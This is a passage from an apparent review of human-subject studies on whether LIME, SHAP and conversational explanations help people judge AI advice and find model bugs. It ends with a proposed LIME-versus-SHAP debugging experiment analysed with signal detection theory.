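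*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows how an overall score can hide whether people are telling good advice from bad. Adding written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations had about the same effect on how often people followed the advice whether it was right or wrong. People overruled wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against concluding that the explanations helped people recognise bad advice.

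Studies of user trust need a control group that sees no explanations, just as studies of accuracy do. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), people followed wrong advice 62.0% of the time with no explanation, 62.5% with a feature-based explanation, and 70.9% when the explanation was a predicted outcome. Without the first figure, a reader might conclude that feature-based explanations protect people from bad advice.

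### Practice at debugging LIME explanations

People might learn to use explanations better by practising on faulty ones. He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) tested this in *To Err Is AI!* with 234 people, who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. A BERT classifier gave advice, and LIME highlighted the ten words that most influenced the classifier. People judged ten reviews, worked through eight practice reviews and then judged ten more. The classifier was right about eight reviews in each set of ten.

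Three groups totaling 177 people spent the practice session debugging. They corrected the highlights, said whether the classifier's label was right, and received feedback on both. A control group judged the same eight reviews without feedback. The table shows the results for the debugging groups.

| Measure | Before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of final answers | 0.67 | 0.63 |
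| Final answers that agreed with the classifier | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Switched after disagreeing | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| RAIR | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| RSR | 0.64 | 0.61 |

After practice, people relied on the classifier less, but not more appropriately. The two ratios added up to 1.02 before practice and 0.91 afterwards, roughly what random switching would give. Only the fall in accuracy was statistically significant, and each person's RSR depends on at most two reviews per set, so the exact totals deserve little weight. Answers to the trust questionnaire hardly changed.

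The practice may not have caused the decline. The change from the first set to the second did not differ significantly between the four groups, including the control group. The session took 51 minutes on average, and people may have got tired.

The training also had a flaw that matters for anyone who debugs with LIME. The "correct" highlights came from He and colleagues, who had adjusted LIME's output to fit guidelines for spotting fake reviews. In one example, the feedback labeled "I" as neutral, although LIME had marked it as a sign of a fake. But if BERT did treat "I" as a sign of a fake, LIME was right, and the participant was learning to replace a faithful explanation with a plausible one that would hide a bug.

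Half the labels in the practice session were wrong, compared with a fifth in the main task. People already underestimated the classifier, guessing that it had been right on about 5.8 reviews in ten, and the practice session was unlikely to correct them. They would have scored 80% in the main task by accepting every label. Everyone saw LIME's highlights, so the experiment can't show whether the highlights helped or hurt.

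### Dashboards and chatbots

In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) had 306 people decide whether loan applicants were creditworthy, with advice from a model that was right 70% of the time. One of the five groups got no explanations. The other four could consult explanations from five methods, including SHAP. One of these groups used a dashboard and three used a chatbot. Two of the chatbots followed a script, and one of these also steered people back to the features behind their first answer. The third chatbot ran on GPT-4.

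| Group | Agreement with the model | RAIR | RSR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 0.74 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Dashboard | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| Scripted chatbot | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| Scripted chatbot with steering | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.63 |

All four explanation groups agreed with the model significantly more often than the advice-only group, and all four were significantly worse at keeping a right answer when the model's advice was wrong. Accuracy did not differ significantly. The explanations made the model more persuasive, whether or not it was right. On average, people with explanations switched to the right answer in 48% to 60% of the cases where the model could have corrected them, but they gave up a right answer in 71% to 89% of the cases where they started out right and the model was wrong.

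The GPT-4 group spent the longest on the task, averaging about an hour compared with 22 minutes for the advice-only group, and had the lowest RSR. Of the explanation groups, it was also the worst at naming the features that mattered most to the model, as ranked by SHAP. GPT-4 is an old model now, but a more fluent chatbot would not necessarily be less persuasive.

The dashboard and the scripted chatbots significantly raised only one of the three scores on the trust questionnaire, the one for how understandable and predictable the model seemed. People in those groups felt they understood the model better, but this did not help them notice its mistakes. Each group had access to all five methods, so these results can't be attributed to SHAP in particular. The data was also tabular.

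### Data scientists with SHAP

Most of the people in these experiments were not specialists, but Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, studied data scientists working with census records. Some used SHAP, and others used a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature and so needs no post-hoc explanation.

Kaur and her co-authors first watched 11 data scientists examine a model whose data contained four deliberate faults. In one, the age of some high earners was recorded as 38, the average. Chen, Johnson and colleagues also used this fault in their bug-detection test. The others were duplicate categories, a feature that appeared twice under different names, and working hours in arbitrary bands. Any expression of confusion or suspicion counted as finding a fault, but the participants found one in only 11 of 44 chances. They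 rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

Some participants used the charts to explain away a fault. One SHAP user ran a statistical test on the suspicious ages and concluded, "Test of means says the same thing as SHAP about Age. All's good!" SHAP had correctly shown that the model relied on the value 38, but the participant took that as confirmation that the pattern was real.

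In a follow-up survey of 197 people with machine-learning experience, about half saw normal charts and half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. This is a good control because anyone who reads the chart critically should object to the scrambled version. People who saw the scrambled charts had less confidence in the model, and the drop was clearer among GAM users. But ratings of whether the model was ready for deployment did not differ significantly between the two versions. Across all groups, about two thirds thought it was ready.

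Only 5.6% of survey respondents could accurately say what the score axis meant in an explanation of a single prediction. More experienced respondents read the charts more accurately and gave lower deployment ratings. The survey shows that many professionals will approve a model whose explanation makes no sense, but it had no group without charts, so it can't show that SHAP made people more willing to deploy the model.

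### A fair test of SHAP against LIME

None of these experiments compares SHAP with LIME on finding and repairing bugs in a text model, but their weaknesses suggest how to design one that does. Researchers could expand the film-review study proposed earlier by training several classifiers, half on normal data and half on data with a planted cue such as "movie". Each participant would examine a few of the models without knowing which had a bug. For each model, they would choose which reviews to read, decide whether the model was faulty and mark any words it should not rely on.

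Random assignment would put each person in one of four groups, which would see the predictions with no scores, random scores, LIME scores or SHAP scores. Keeping each person in one group prevents practice with one method from improving their results with another.

**No scores.** This group shows how many bugs people find just by reading reviews and predictions. The 2016 word-deletion experiment with LIME lacked one.

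Coloured words may make people read more carefully or accept the model's predictions more readily, whatever the colours mean. Lai and Tan found that people followed a model's predictions more often even when the highlighted words were random. Shuffling each review's real scores among its words would control for this, because the colours would stay equally strong but no longer show which words mattered to the model.

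Both groups would see the top ten words in the same colours, which would remove the difference in display that complicated the experiment on AI-text detectors. Partition SHAP would lose one of its advantages, because it would have to split its phrases into single words. Researchers who want to compare the packages as installed could add two groups with the standard displays.

LIME and SHAP should be compared using the same number of classifier runs, since both improve with more runs, up to a point. If one gets 500 runs per review and the other gets 5,000, the comparison partly measures the difference in runs. Both should also explain the same output, either the probability or the log-odds.

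Clean models, which have no bug, are included to measure how often people raise false alarms. If every model had a bug, a participant could get a perfect score by calling them all faulty.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalysed Lai and Tan's hotel-review data, in which stating the model's accuracy helped people more than highlights did. The reanalysis suggests this was because the accuracy showed people how the advice related to the truth, while the highlights did not. Every group should therefore see the same test accuracy, since that number alone could improve a group's performance.

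To test repairs on fresh data, the researchers would retrain each model in the same way, without the words the participant marked, and test it on new reviews where "movie" no longer predicts the label. They would also test it on ordinary reviews, to catch repairs that remove good evidence. If a participant's changes to a clean model lower its accuracy, that should count against the participant's group.

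After giving a final verdict on each model, participants would separately rate their trust in the model and the usefulness of the explanation. The researchers would report trust for buggy models and for clean ones, since a good explanation should widen the gap in trust between the two. A short question about what the scores mean would test whether participants understood the display.

### Finding bugs or flagging everything

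Suppose group A flags 80% of the buggy models and 60% of the clean ones, while group B flags 60% of the buggy models and 20% of the clean ones. Group A seems to have the better explanations if we count only the buggy models.

Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell two things apart from the general readiness to say yes. It assumes that every model makes a more or less suspicious impression, and that a person flags any model whose impression passes some threshold. The impressions of clean models form one bell curve and those of buggy models another, with the same width. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines sensitivity, written d′, as the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the formulas:

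d′ = Φ⁻¹(*H*) − Φ⁻¹(*F*)

*c* = −½ [Φ⁻¹(*H*) + Φ⁻¹(*F*)]

*H* is the share of buggy models that people flag, and *F* is the share of clean models that they flag. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 0.5 becomes 0, 0.6 becomes 0.25 and 0.8 becomes 0.84. The criterion *c* is negative for people who flag readily and positive for people who need more convincing.

| Group | Buggy models flagged | Clean models flagged | d′ | *c* | Correct verdicts, half buggy |
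|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% | 0.59 | −0.55 | 60% |
| B | 60% | 20% | 1.09 | +0.29 | 70% |

Group B is much better at telling buggy models from clean ones. If its members flagged models as readily as group A's do, with false alarms on 60% of clean models, they would catch about 91% of the buggy ones. If group A's members were as selective as group B's, they would catch about 40%. Group A finds more bugs only because its members are more inclined to distrust any model, and a trust questionnaire could make this look like healthy scepticism.

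Distrust can still be a sensible policy. Suppose a company has 100 models and ten have bugs. Group A would catch eight of the bugs and flag 54 clean models, while group B would catch six and flag 18. If a missed bug costs more than 18 times as much as a needless investigation, the company does better with A. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives a formula for the best threshold, which depends on these costs and on how common bugs are. But a company can ask people to be more suspicious in a single sentence of instructions, whereas the explanation is meant to make them better at telling buggy models from clean ones.

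When each person judges only a few models, some people will flag all the buggy ones or none of the clean ones, and Φ⁻¹ of 1 or 0 is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to each count of flagged models and 1 to each total number of models, so five out of five becomes 5.5/6, or 0.92. Estimates for one person are still very rough, so it is better to compare groups.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied the same mathematics to advice, where a hit means following a model that is right and a false alarm means following one that is wrong. Across ten datasets, when people disagreed with the advice, they adopted it 34% of the time if it was correct and resisted it 80% of the time if it was wrong. These figures imply a d′ of about 0.43 and a *c* of about 0.63, so people were not very good at telling correct advice from wrong advice and were reluctant to take either.

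Berger and colleagues also looked at 16 conditions with explanations, six of which used LIME on beer or book reviews. They expected explanations to help people tell good advice from bad, but found no clear pattern. This is fairly broad evidence against a reliable benefit for advice-taking, but it doesn't cover debugging, where people judge whether the whole model has a fault rather than whether one label is right.

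### Objections to the design

The test would need many participants. If the true rates of correct verdicts in two groups were 60% and 70%, the researchers would need about 350 verdicts per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each person judged four models, that would require nearly 90 people per group and about 350 people in total, or more if each person's verdicts tend to be alike. This is large but not unusual, since the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had 309 participants on average. A smaller trial could drop the random-scores group, but the researchers would then not know whether any benefit came from the scores or the colours.

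A more serious objection is that planted bugs are easier to find than real ones. LIME is good at finding a single decisive word, so a test built around such words would overstate its usefulness. Kaur and her co-authors partly addressed this by interviewing six data scientists about everyday problems and then planting those problems in the data. Researchers could do the same for text, with faults such as duplicated posts, leftover formatting or inconsistent labels. They could include cues that involve two words or only weakly predict the label. They could also use a real, well-understood fault, such as the newsgroup headers, if participants hadn't heard of it.

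Bugs would also be more common in the experiment than in most people's work, and participants who expect half the models to be faulty will flag more models. In signal detection theory, this changes the response criterion *c* but not the sensitivity d′. The experiment's false-alarm rates would therefore poorly predict those in a company, but the comparison of d′ between LIME and SHAP could still hold.

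Finally, crowd workers differ from developers. Twenty of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used novices, and in half of the 22, the researchers acknowledged problems with recruiting lay people or using tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. Developers may notice stray tokens that mean nothing to a lay reader, and they know what retraining can fix. The survey of data scientists suggests that experience makes people more cautious, but that many experienced people still approve models on intuition. Researchers could run the film-review test with crowd workers, who can recognize a good reason for a positive review, and repeat it with a smaller group of developers who each examine more models. If the two groups ranked LIME and SHAP differently, the developers' results would be the better guide for other developers.
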